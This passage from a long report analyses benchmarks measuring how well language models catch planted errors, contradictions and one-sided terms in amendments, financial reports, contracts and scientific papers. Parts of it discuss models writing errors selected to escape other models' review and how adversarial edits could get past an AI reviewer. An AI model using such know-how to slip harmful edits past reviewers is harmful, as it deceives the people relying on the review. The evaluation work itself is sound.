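| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 72.5% | 52.7% |

With the original wording, the models barely beat difflib at finding contradictions. Rephrasing sharply lowered difflib's score because difflib counted harmless rewording as contradictions. The models' scores on contradictions also fell, even though the contradictory passages had not changed, while their scores on additions stayed about the same. Results were similar on a smaller set of 44 English paragraph pairs, where GPT-5.2 scored 27.9% on contradictions and 73.7% on additions.

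The strict matching rule explains some of the low scores. When Rykov and colleagues required only 25% of the words to match, GPT-5.2's score on contradictions rose from 29.8% to 51.1%. A model that marks a whole clause when the annotators marked three words would fail under the strict rule but would still point a lawyer to the right place. The task also involves judgment, since the two annotators agreed only 71.2% of the time before they settled their differences.

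LegDiff's additions include text that appears only in the older version, so LegDiff can't be used to tell whether deleted provisions are harder to notice than new ones. Its changes are also ordinary amendments that nobody was trying to hide. Every pair of paragraphs contains a change, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would report a change in a paragraph that had only been rephrased. Such paragraphs would make up most of what the model reviewed in a long contract with a single adversarial edit.

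## Inconsistencies planted in financial reports

When a reviewer has no earlier version to compare with, the document itself has to supply the evidence of an error. FIND, the dataset behind several examples above, is probably the most careful test of that kind of review. It has 500 documents, 375 for testing and 125 for development, each with one error that a financial expert planted. The test documents come in equal numbers from five sources:

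- labor reports, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes employment and economic trends
- presale reports, in which the rating agency S&P analyzes a bond deal before the sale
- 10-Qs, the quarterly reports that public companies file with US regulators
- bond disclosures, which cities, school districts and other local governments publish for investors
- non-fiction books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library

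Lovering and colleagues interviewed financial experts to compile a list of error types, and a team of experts then planted the errors. Creating, annotating and reviewing each error took two hours on average, or about 1,000 hours for the whole dataset. For each document, the team received a suggestion about what type of error to plant, whether it should involve text or tables, and how far apart the conflicting passages should be. They could depart from the suggestion because good inconsistencies are hard to invent.

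The errors in FIND were meant to be varied and realistic, and nobody designed them to escape notice. Recall on FIND therefore measures how well a reviewer catches mistakes a tired analyst might make.

### Three kinds of error

More than half of the test errors (204) are numeric. One is in a school district's enrollment table, where the rows for 2019–2020 (180, 1,507, 1,174, 838 and 1,509) add up to 5,208, but the table gives the total as 5,155. The totals for the other three years are correct. A reviewer can find the error from the 2019–2020 column alone, but only by adding up the rows.

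Another 63 errors are conceptual, like the sentence that puts long-term deferred revenue under short-term liabilities.

The remaining 108 are structural, such as a wrong cross-reference or a missing item that the document promises. In a labor report on people with disabilities, a paragraph about people who work part time because they could not find full-time jobs ends with "See table 3", but Table 3 covers occupations. A reviewer has to follow a reference that most readers would skip to catch this.

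### How many errors the models found

The prompt told each model to list every inconsistency it could find. A model limited to one answer could have reported a genuine mistake in the original document and received no credit. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared each listed item with the planted error and counted the response as correct if any item matched. Its verdicts on 200 responses agreed almost perfectly with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

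GPT-5 had the highest recall of the 11 models in the original experiment, at 64%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 61%. Kensho later added results for newer models, and GPT-5.5 reached 76%.

| Source | Average length in tokens | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor reports | 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 85% | 92% |
| Presale reports | 12,000 | 71% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
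| 10-Qs | 63,000 | 61% | 73% | 69% | 84% |
| Bond disclosures | 123,000 | 40% | 43% | 49% | 60% |
| Books | 109,000 | 45% | 52% | 61% | 63% |
| All | 63,000 | 61% | 64% | 67% | 76% |

Each source has only 75 documents, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, still beat GPT-5 overall, which suggests these scores have been rising fast. Kensho's results stop at GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra. The best current models would probably score higher than 76%.

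Kensho gives no precision for the newer models, even though the scoring favors long lists, since an extra item can only raise the chance of a match. GPT-5 listed about 3 problems per document and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 5, so neither achieved its recall by flagging everything. GPT-5.5 may have listed more.

GPT-5.5 may also have been trained on some of the original documents, and if it memorized them, it would have something close to a reference copy. Lovering and colleagues guarded against this by choosing mostly documents from 2025, which were unlikely to be in the training data of the models they tested, but GPT-5.5 is newer. Memorization is still unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5 by 16 points on the presale reports, which are not generally available to the public, compared with 12 points on average.

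These scores are not directly comparable with those from the financial test by He and colleagues, which includes external conflicts and has stricter scoring.

Structural errors were the hardest to detect in FIND. GPT-5 found 54% of them, compared with 68% of the numeric errors and 70% of the conceptual ones. This fits with models' trouble noticing deleted lines, since some structural errors consist of missing information. But part of the gap comes from where the errors are. More than half of the structural errors are in bond disclosures and books, the two sources with the longest documents, compared with only a third of the numeric errors. After the researchers adjusted for source and length, GPT-5's disadvantage on structural errors shrank to about 10 points, which could be chance. For GPT-5 mini, the adjusted disadvantage was about 20 points, too large to dismiss as chance.

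### Recall and document length

Every model in the original experiment did worse on longer documents. Lovering and colleagues fitted a linear regression that estimated each model's recall from the document's source, its length and the type of error. For both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each additional 10,000 tokens was associated with a drop in recall of 2.6 percentage points. If two bond disclosures contain the same type of error and one is 50,000 tokens (about 85 pages) longer, estimated recall is 13 points lower on the longer one. The drop was steeper for some other models, at 4.0 points per 10,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.3 for OpenAI's o3.

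The same pattern appears within some of the sources. Across all 11 models, average recall was 72% on labor reports of under 10,000 tokens and 45% on those of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, although only six reports were in the longer range. But average recall on presale reports of under 10,000 tokens was only 43%, so they must be harder for some reason besides length. The researchers note that labor reports tend to consist of a few tables and straightforward analysis.

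The regression is hard to read as evidence that length itself lowers recall, because the experts wrote a new error for each document in FIND, and no error appears in both a short document and a long one. A long bond disclosure offers them material that a short labor report lacks, such as tables that depend on other tables. If the errors in long documents are also subtler, recall would fall with length even for a reviewer who stayed equally attentive throughout. Adjusting for three broad types of error cannot remove that difference. A proper test would plant the same error in a document and in a padded version of it, as Chroma did with needles.

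The data rule out truncated inputs and limits on output length as explanations for the missed errors. To save money, the researchers cut off each input at 105,000 tokens, which shortened up to 83 of the 375 test documents. But for GPT-5 and the other leading models, the planted error was always in the part that remained. The models also could have written longer responses than they did.

GPT-5 wrote less for the longer documents. It averaged 13,700 tokens per presale report, presumably mostly reasoning, and 10,000 per bond disclosure, though the average bond disclosure is ten times as long. Since the number of pairs of passages that could conflict grows faster than the text, GPT-5 must have checked a far smaller share of them in the bond disclosures. It listed only slightly more problems for the bond disclosures, an average of 4.3 compared with 3.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more for the bond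 disclosures than for the presale reports, but less than one and a half times as much.

Something similar happens with fiction. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had a language model list the contradictions in AI-written stories. The number it reported per 10,000 words was roughly 40% lower in 50,000-word stories than in 20,000-word ones, and lower still in 100,000-word stories. If the second drop was about as large as the first, the model reported fewer than twice as many contradictions in a story five times as long. Wan and Chen say the rate fell because the model couldn't list every contradiction in such a long text, not because the longer stories were better written.

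*Policy Central* (2026) gives better evidence that length itself matters. It describes a system for finding conflicts and duplication among police policies. At first, the model read about 6,000 provisions at a time, and the system found 35% of the known problems. When the developers cut this to about 1,500 provisions, the system found 45% of the known problems in the same policies, and 17 of the 26 outright conflicts, up from 12. The problems stayed the same, so their subtlety cannot explain the change. But the shorter input also required more calls to the model, at 2.3 times the cost, and the extra calls may have helped as much as the shorter input.

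### Errors that every model missed

In FIND's original experiment, all seven closed-source models missed the planted error in 78 of the 375 test documents. If each model had kept its actual recall on each source but missed errors independently of the others, this would have happened in only about 11 documents. Together, the seven models found 79% of the errors, compared with 64% for GPT-5 alone, so a second opinion from another model helps less than the individual scores suggest.

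The 78 documents in which all seven models missed the error are long, with a median of about 76,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the rest. Structural errors make up 45% of the errors in this group and 25% in the rest. The evidence for the error also tends to appear later in the document. Bond disclosures are the most common type of document in the group, and all seven models missed the error in 47% of the bond disclosures tested.

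A language model can find errors that all seven earlier models missed. GPT-5.5's 60% recall on bond disclosures works out to 45 documents, while the earlier models together found the errors in about 40, so GPT-5.5 must have found at least about 5 that none of them did.

Recall might be lower if the errors were spread evenly through the document. The experts put most of them in the first half, and on average the evidence is 30% of the way through. About three quarters of GPT-5's reports also point to the early pages, though its reports about later pages are just as likely to be correct.

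### Errors that the authors had missed

Lovering and colleagues found that many of the GPT-5 reports that matched no planted error described real mistakes in the original documents. They sampled 25 documents from each source and had the financial experts grade these reports. For the five FIND sources, the experts judged that 52.5% of the reports described real inconsistencies and another 14% were helpful anyway, for example because they pointed out something ambiguous. This comes to a little over one real error and a little over one false alarm per document.

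The researchers repeated the exercise with 50 papers on language processing and graded the results themselves. Of 196 reports, 136 described real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had not caught. One results table listed a precision of 43.24, a recall of 48.07 and an F1 of 63.66 for the same system. F1 always lies between precision and recall, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

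Whether an error counted as real was partly a matter of opinion. Before discussing their disagreements, the financial experts had given the same grade to only 59% of the reports, and the two researchers had agreed on 68%. Most of the confirmed errors were minor, and none of those in the papers changed a conclusion.

A larger study got higher precision from the same model. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to build a checker that lists possible errors in one pass and tries to remove the false ones in a second. They ran it on 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged at least one error in all but 19. The researchers checked 316 of the flagged errors from 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. But when they planted 90 errors in their own papers, the checker found only 60% of them, so a paper with few flagged errors may still contain many.

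Lovering and colleagues also tried the models on drafts of their own paper. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found five mistakes that the team had overlooked, including a running time of 6 hours for 420 documents that did not match the stated 2.1 minutes per document. Gemini also caught an error that the team had planted as a test, but GPT-5 missed it. Even after several runs, neither model found that the columns of an appendix table were in the wrong order, an error that one of the researchers found by hand.

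The published version still has at least two errors. It describes 13 out of 2,940 responses as less than 0.05%, when the share is about 0.44%. The results for four of the weaker models also disagree between tables. The breakdown by source gives Google's two Gemma 3 models an average recall of 20% and 23%, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models 6% each. The breakdown by type implies almost exactly the reverse, so the two pairs of rows were apparently swapped in one table. Neither error affects the conclusions, but both remained after review by the authors and peer reviewers, and after whatever checks the models did on the final draft.

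### Errors that people had already found

Reports like these show that a model can find errors that people miss, but not how many errors the model itself misses. Measuring that requires a list of real errors that are already known, and Lovering and colleagues had two such lists.

For the first set, the researchers compared successive versions of research papers to find inconsistencies that their authors had later corrected, then gave GPT-5 the uncorrected versions. GPT-5 found 12 of the 25 known errors. This set leans toward errors that people can notice, since the authors had noticed them all.

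The second set consisted of 45 financial reports in which analysts had found errors, mostly in long tables. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest recall, finding 5 of the 45 errors (11%), and GPT-5 found 3. The evidence for each error consists of 19 passages on average, usually table cells, compared with 5 in FIND. A model working from a prompt alone has to choose the right column and add it up correctly, while a spreadsheet would check every total at once. Length is a less likely explanation for the low recall, because these reports are shorter on average than FIND's documents.

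FIND's planted errors may be much easier to catch than real ones, though 45 reports is a small sample and long sums are only one kind of error. Real errors in a published report have already got past the people who prepared it, while the planted errors were added after those people had finished checking. An adversarial edit would be more like the errors that got past people, at least if the person making it knew how the document would be checked.

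GPT-5 listed about four problems in each report, and the experts judged half of those they graded to be real. So in a typical report, GPT-5 missed the one error on the analysts' list but found about two others.

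## Altered clauses and drafting errors in contracts

Contracts define their own terms and cross-reference their sections, so changing a word in one place can easily cause a conflict elsewhere. The CLAUSE dataset, used in the yes-or-no test where Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly everything, has 7,514 altered contracts with 23,955 planted flaws. Roy Choudhury and colleagues made 4,711 of the contracts from the commercial agreements in CUAD and the other 2,803 from ContractNLI, a collection of about 600 contracts, mostly non-disclosure agreements (NDAs).

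They planted five types of flaw:

- ambiguities, such as vague wording or two definitions of the same term
- omissions of text that the contract needs
- misaligned terminology, such as using a defined term in a different sense
- structural flaws, such as a broken cross-reference
- inconsistencies, such as one section that requires a company to store data for five years and another that requires it to delete the data within two

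Each type has two forms, one that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with a law, for ten categories in total.

### How a model wrote the flaws

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the alterations. The prompt gave it a role, such as senior compliance officer, examples of one category of flaw, and instructions to plant five or six in the contract. For a conflict with the law, the model also had to identify the applicable jurisdiction, name a real law, explain the conflict and supply two links to the law's text. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read the linked text and judged whether the change was a strong contradiction. Each contract ended up with about three flaws on average.

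Three specialists in language processing checked a sample of the flaws and confirmed 98.6% of them. (The paper gives the sample size as both 25% of the dataset and 13,275 flaws, which would be 55%.) But it would take a lawyer to judge whether the legal conflicts are real, and some look doubtful.

One altered contract is an endorsement agreement between a company and a celebrity. In the original, the company needs the celebrity's prior written approval for certain uses. In the altered version, it "should aim to obtain" approval. The model cited a section of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, that prohibits false endorsement. But that law does not require endorsement contracts to give the celebrity a veto, so the altered clause appears to be legal but worse for the celebrity.

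An example in the prompt has a similar problem. It weakens a contractor's duty to comply with zoning laws so that the contractor need only make reasonable efforts to comply, but zoning laws bind the contractor whatever the contract says. A reviewer that reports no conflict with the law in such a case may be right.

### What the models flagged

In the yes-or-no test, the models judged both original and altered contracts. Roy Choudhury and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall, from which we can calculate how often each model answered "yes" for an unaltered contract. In the test for internal ambiguities in NDAs, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an accuracy of 54.0%, a precision of 37.3% and a recall of 89.7%. These figures imply that about 286 of every 1,000 NDAs contained planted flaws. The model flagged about 257 of those, and also about 431 (60%) of the 714 unaltered NDAs.

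The same calculation for all four models gives the following shares of contracts flagged, averaged over the five types of flaw:

| Model | Commercial, internal conflict | Commercial, conflict with law | Commercial, unaltered | NDA, internal conflict | NDA, conflict with law | NDA, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 53% | 81% | 91% | 74% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 79% | 73% | 86% | 75% | 60% |
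| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 92% | 95% | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 57% | 88% | 21% | 21% | 70% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best at telling altered contracts from unaltered ones, at least for NDAs. It had also written the flaws, which may have helped it recognize them.

Several of the other results are worse than guessing. For example, Llama flagged 21% of the altered NDAs and 70% of the unaltered ones, whereas a model that guessed would flag both equally often. The two groups of contracts must have differed in some other way, or something went wrong in the scoring, because overlooking the flaws would not make a model flag altered contracts less often than unaltered ones.

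Because Gemini 2.0 Flash had some success with NDAs, its results there give the best indication of which flaws are harder to notice:

| Type of flaw | Internal conflict | Conflict with law |
|---|---|---|
| Structural flaw | 94% | 83% |
| Ambiguity | 90% | 69% |
| Inconsistency | 89% | 79% |
| Misaligned terminology | 79% | 80% |
| Omission | 77% | 63% |

Omissions were the hardest to detect in both columns. When the missing text was something the law supposedly required, the model flagged 63% of the NDAs, barely more than the 60% it flagged when nothing was wrong. This fits the trouble models have noticing deleted lines even when they can compare the text with the original. Conflicts with the law were harder to detect than internal ones for every type except misaligned terminology, perhaps because the reviewer has to know the law or because some of the conflicts are not real.

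Three of the four models did better on NDAs than on commercial contracts, measured by the gap between their results on altered and unaltered contracts. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the NDAs are harder because F1 scores are lower on them, but F1 also depends on how many contracts contain flaws. About half of the commercial contracts and 30% of the NDAs do. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore have an F1 of about 67% on the commercial contracts and 46% on the NDAs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 averaged 64% and 48%, so the drop is very little evidence that NDAs are harder.

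### Errors in the original contracts

Some of the apparent false alarms may also be correct, because unaltered contracts have errors of their own. *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* (Carolino, 2026) reports on a study by Spellbook, a company that sells AI software for contracts. The study examined agreements that public companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which is also the source of CUAD's contracts. If CUAD's unaltered contracts have errors at the same rate, a perfect reviewer would answer "yes" for 60% of them.

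Spellbook has a commercial interest in finding mistakes in human drafting, and many of the errors it found were minor. It classed 2.5% as high-risk, meaning that they changed the agreement in a way that significantly hurt at least one party. One example in Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* is a set of notes from a large technology company. The notes said that interest starts to accrue on the maturity date, thirty years away, instead of the issue date. Read literally, they never pay interest. This was a drafting error, but an adversarial edit could make the same small change with the same effect.

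### Locating and explaining the flaws

In a harder test, the models saw only altered contracts and had to classify the flaw as an internal conflict or a conflict with the law, or answer that there was none. Always choosing the same type of flaw would be right about half the time. The models scored between 47% and 64% on the commercial contracts, depending on the type of flaw, and between 48% and 73% on the NDAs.

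In the hardest test, the models had to quote every flawed passage and explain the flaw. A quotation counted as a match if it shared at least one sentence with the altered passage, so a model could improve its chances by quoting more of the contract. The quotations overlapped with the altered passages by 61% to 75%, measured by shared words, but this figure describes how exact the quotations were, not how many flaws the models found. With a worked example in the prompt, the models missed fewer flaws but also reported more that matched none of the planted ones.

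GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was one of the four models tested, graded the explanations from 0 to 5. The explanations scored about 4 for clarity but only 2.1 to 3.0 for accuracy and 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness, so someone who relied on them would often be misled about the problem. For conflicts with the law, even the best model named the expected law less than 14% of the time, partly because several laws can apply to one clause and the answer key contains only the one that Gemini 2.0 Flash chose.

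None of the four models was among the strongest of 2025, so these results say little about what current models can do.

### The last check before signing

Before the parties sign a contract, a lawyer usually checks it once more for drafting errors, a step called scrubbing. *ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. Its benchmark has 44 agreements from CUAD. Nine lawyers with at least eight years of practice recorded the errors already there and inserted more so that each category had enough examples.

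The benchmark has 3,014 items in nine categories. About half of them (1,505) are defined terms that the model has to extract. The 1,509 errors are in the other eight categories and include 689 capitalized terms that the contract never defines, 317 defined terms that are not capitalized, and 130 references to the wrong party.

If a contract defines "Confidential Information" as documents marked confidential, a clause that omits the capitals could cover much more, or the parties could argue about whether it does. A wrong cross-reference is a similarly small error. In one example, a clause refers to section 9.1 instead of section 10.1.

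The model gets a whole contract and one category at a time, and must list each error with its location. The main score is the average recall across the nine categories, because missed errors are worse than false alarms.

At first, according to the abstract of *ContractScrub* for the machine learning conference ICML, only one model had an average recall above 0.60. The August 2026 version of the abstract instead reports that only one reached 0.75, perhaps because Bang and colleagues added a newer model or revised the test. Thomson Reuters, which helped develop the benchmark, also used it to evaluate its own language model, Thomson. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, compare it with other models on ContractScrub and on the multiple-choice section of the US bar exam:

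| Model | ContractScrub, average recall | Bar exam, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 95.9% |
| Thomson 1.0 Large | 56.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.8% | 88.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 40.9% | 86.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 77.3% |

Models that could pass a bar exam missed at least a third of the items in a routine check that requires little legal knowledge. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, would probably do better.

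The average may also overstate how many errors the models found, because it includes the extraction of defined terms. If a model found 95% of the defined terms and 55% of the errors in each of the other eight categories, its score would be (95 + 8 × 55) / 9, or about 59%. The score also doesn't count false alarms, so a model can raise its score by listing more suspected errors.

Thomson Reuters built its model by giving Qwen3.5 further training, much of it on legal work, which raised the score from 40.9% to 56.3%. But a version of Qwen3.5 whose only further training was meant to change its values scored 55.4%. Most of the improvement may therefore have little to do with legal knowledge, although values training did not help a smaller Qwen model.

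Ordinary software could probably catch many of these errors. About two thirds involve capitalized terms without definitions or defined terms without capitals, and a program can list every capitalized phrase and look for its definition. Excluding names and headings would still take some judgment, but the program would apply the same check throughout the document.

### Who made the errors, and how many there are

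CLAUSE and ContractScrub both use commercial agreements from CUAD, but their scores measure different things. The flaws in CLAUSE should be easier for models to recognize, because a model had to approve each one. Relying on models also left doubtful flaws in the answer key, which lowers the scores of reviewers that sensibly ignore them. In ContractScrub, lawyers decided what counted as an error. They also recorded the errors already in the contracts, so a model gets credit for finding them, whereas CLAUSE would count them as false alarms.

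The number of errors per contract differs even more. Spellbook found an average of about one drafting issue per contract, with 0.85 for larger companies and 1.31 for the rest. The altered contracts in CLAUSE have about three flaws each, and those in ContractScrub have about 34 errors.

In a yes-or-no test, a contract with several flaws gives the reviewer several chances to notice one. If the reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each flaw independently, it will notice at least one in 66% of contracts with three flaws (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% of contracts with one. Someone making an adversarial edit may need only a single change, so detection rates for contracts with three flaws would overstate how often the reviewer notices such an edit, even if everything else were equal.

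ContractScrub counts each error separately, so having more errors does not raise the score in the same way. More errors may lower it, because a model that stops after listing ten undefined terms misses the rest. Repeated errors also count separately, so a model that fails to notice that a term is undefined can lose credit everywhere the contract uses it. However, the prompt names the type of error to look for, which gives the model a big advantage over a reviewer that has to search for anything suspicious.

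Length probably matters less to the comparison. *CUAD* (2021) reports that its contracts range from a few pages to well over a hundred, and both tests draw on them. NDAs are usually shorter than commercial agreements, which could explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on them. But the altered NDAs also had more flaws, an average of 4.0 compared with 2.7, so the effects of length and number of flaws are hard to separate.

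### Clauses that favor the other side

Neither benchmark is designed to test whether a reviewer notices a clause that is valid, consistent with the rest of the contract and bad for the client. ContractScrub defines an error as a departure from the contract's own conventions, so a $10 million liability cap is correct if the contract applies it consistently.

The closest category in CLAUSE is ambiguities that conflict with the law, where the model was prompted to make a firm duty vague, as in the endorsement agreement. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 69% of the NDAs with such changes and 60% of the unaltered ones. For commercial contracts, the figures were 77% and 73%. Weakening several duties in a contract therefore made little difference to its answers. But this is one older model, and it was asked about discrepancies, not terms that might hurt a client.

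*XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026), a report on a small open model for Japanese law, provides more direct evidence. One of its tests uses 93 clauses based on model contracts from the Japan Patent Office. The reviewer acts for a startup, reads one clause proposed by the other side, and lists the risks, the points to negotiate and better wording. Claude Opus 5.5 grades each review against a checklist of three to six points from the official commentary.

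XLaw-JP covered 24% of the points. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5%, though it graded its own reviews and may have scored them too high. In one case, a trademark license lets a partner use the startup's brand. Under Japanese trademark law, if the partner misuses the mark, anyone can demand that the authorities cancel the registration. XLaw-JP objected to the lack of royalties and the license's unclear scope but missed this risk, which Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned.

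Shin writes that XLaw-JP is weakest on clauses altered to disadvantage the client, but gives no separate figure for them. The overall scores are not detection rates, since a review can identify the main problem with a clause and still omit half of the points in the commentary. Every clause in the test has something to discuss, so the results do not show whether a model would wrongly flag a fair clause.

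Shin also planted one-sided terms in 322 sound clauses, but used them to train the model, not to test it. The 26 kinds of terms included unlimited liability for one side only and a unilateral right to cut prices. Of 1,094 planted problems, 897 passed a check by the model. The model then reviewed the altered clauses using a private note that listed the points to make, and only 373 of its reviews covered them all. Training on those reviews left the test score almost unchanged, at 24.2%. Shin suggests that spotting planted problems is a different skill from anticipating the consequences that the official commentary emphasizes, such as trouble with a later sale of the startup.

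This is very little evidence, and none of it shows how often a reviewer misses a one-sided clause in a complete contract. Shin's reviewers had only one clause to read and knew which party they represented. Someone who uploads a fifty-page agreement and asks whether it looks all right gives the reviewer much more to read and may not say which party they are.

LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) comes closer to ordinary practice but does not count missed clauses. LegalOn, which sells contract review software, had a language model compare the software's reviews with those of general-purpose models and choose the more accurate, complete and useful one. A review can therefore be chosen even if it misses the same bad clause as the other.

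Lawyers often deal with one-sided terms with the help of a playbook, a list of the terms a client will accept. If a playbook limits the client's liability to $1 million, a cap of $10 million violates it, however well the cap fits the rest of the contract. Like a reference copy, a playbook replaces an open-ended judgment with a specific check, but it doesn't require an earlier version of the document. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) used a playbook to test models and lawyers on ten procurement contracts.

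But a playbook covers only certain terms, and someone who knows which ones can change something else. A reviewer then has to rely on clues in the contract. For instance, a $10 million liability cap would look odd in a contract that requires $1 million of insurance, but the mismatch would not prove that anyone had changed the cap.

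## Errors planted in scientific papers

The contract tests provide little evidence about harmful edits that fit the rest of a document. Scientific papers are a better source of such evidence, because reviewers are supposed to judge whether a paper's methods support its claims as well as whether its numbers agree. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built *FLAWS*, a benchmark of 713 altered papers from the 2025 ICML conference. They had language models plant one error in each so that one of the paper's main claims no longer held.

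### How the models planted the errors

Xi and colleagues gave 623 papers to both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The procedure was the same for each model:

1. The model lists the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error that undermines the claim. The instructions rule out typos and other obvious mistakes.
3. A fresh copy of the model discards invalid errors, such as those that only restate a limitation of the paper, and then those that it considers too easy.
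4. A program inserts each remaining error into the paper, unless it can't locate the passage that the model meant to replace.
5. Another fresh copy reads the altered paper, knowing that someone has broken a claim, and searches for the error. If it succeeds, the researchers discard the error.
6. The researchers turn the altered papers into PDFs and pick one error per paper.

| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
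|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Valid | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Not too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Inserted into the paper | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Missed in the search | 1,560 | 632 |
| In a working PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| In the benchmark | 448 | 265 |

Each error in FLAWS has therefore already gone undetected in one search by a leading model. This makes the benchmark closer to an adversarial setting than FIND or CLAUSE, although nobody stood to gain from the errors.

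One of the altered papers is about researchers who collude by bidding to review each other's work. In the original, a bid doubles the score that determines who reviews which paper, but in the altered version it adds 0.1. For a typical match between researcher and paper in one of the datasets, a bid used to raise the score from 0.26 to 0.52 and now raises it to only 0.36. This undermines the claim that colluders can be assigned up to 30% of each other's papers without detection, since their bids might be too weak. But the new formula looks reasonable, so to object to it, a reviewer would have to know which formula the conference used or work out how the smaller bonus would affect the results.

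### Scoring and results

The reviewer gets the PDF and quotes up to 10 passages that it thinks contain errors, with the most important first. Xi and colleagues report how often at least one of the top k passages matches the planted error. The answer key contains the altered passages and any others that the error affects. A quotation matches if a language model judges that it does, or if its similarity to a passage in the key is above 0.5, where

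similarity = 1 − d / n.

Here d is the edit distance between the two passages and n is the length of the longer one, both counted in words. Two 20-word passages that differ in 7 words have a similarity of 0.65.

| Reviewer | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | Median number of passages quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
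| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

The models differ much less at k = 3 than at k = 10, so a large part of GPT-5's lead comes from its longer lists. Even GPT-5 rarely put the planted error first. All five models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

A reviewer gets credit for quoting the right passage, whether or not it identifies what is wrong there. In the paper about collusion, Grok 4 quoted the altered formula as the sixth of its seven passages, which counts as a success at k = 10 and a failure at k = 3. The model that judged the match rejected it, but the wording was similar enough to earn credit anyway. Grok 4 may have had an unrelated objection to the formula. The answer key for this error also includes the paper's headline result, which a reviewer could quote for many other reasons. A reviewer that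 understood the problem but quoted the wrong passage would get no credit.

These problems probably don't change the results much. The automatic scoring agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases. The annotators judged 53 of 59 errors written by Gemini and 57 of 59 written by GPT-5 to be valid, so a perfect reviewer should still score at least about 90%.

### Stronger writers and stronger reviewers

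All five reviewers found fewer of the errors planted by GPT-5 than of those planted by Gemini. DeepSeek's model, which planted none of the errors, found 39.3% of Gemini's and 28.3% of GPT-5's at k = 10. This suggests that as models get better at finding errors, they also get better at producing errors that are hard to find.

We can get a rough idea of which effect is larger by pairing each writer with itself as the reviewer:

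| Writer and reviewer | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro for both | 19.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5 for both | 14.7% | 30.9% |

When GPT-5 replaces Gemini as both the writer of the errors and the reviewer, the reviewer does better if it lists ten passages but worse if it lists three. Whether reviewers keep up with writers may therefore depend on how long a list someone is willing to read. But this compares only two models, on different sets of papers, so it can't establish a trend.

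It is also unclear whether GPT-5 writes subtler errors. It rejected 81% of its valid errors as too easy, while Gemini rejected 16%, and this stricter selection could explain the whole difference. This may not matter to someone who wants to get an adversarial edit past a reviewer, because knowing which errors a reviewer will catch is useful however subtle the first drafts are.

### Why the scores are lower than on FIND

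GPT-5 found 64% of the planted errors in FIND and 39.1% in FLAWS. It was asked to look for errors in both tests, so neither the model nor the request explains the gap. Length probably doesn't explain it either, since the conference papers in FLAWS are usually much shorter than the bond disclosures in FIND.

One difference between FIND and FLAWS is the evidence a reviewer needs. Every error in FIND comes with passages that prove it, often by giving two different numbers that should be equal. The errors in FLAWS are supposed to be identifiable from the text, but the instructions called for errors that take expert knowledge to recognize. A reviewer that compared every pair of sentences in the collusion paper might still accept the new bidding formula.

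The selection of errors may matter even more. In step 5, Gemini found 47% of its own errors, and the researchers discarded those. GPT-5 found 44% of the rest. If it would have found 85% of the discarded errors, which is only a guess, its recall on all of them would have been 0.47 × 85% + 0.53 × 44%, or about 63%, almost the same as its score on FIND. The GPT-5 checker by Bianchi and colleagues also found 60% of the errors planted in its developers' own papers, so scientific papers may not be much harder to check than financial reports.

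The scoring is stricter in FLAWS as well, because only the quotations count. In FIND, a clear explanation is enough.

### Asking for a review or asking for errors

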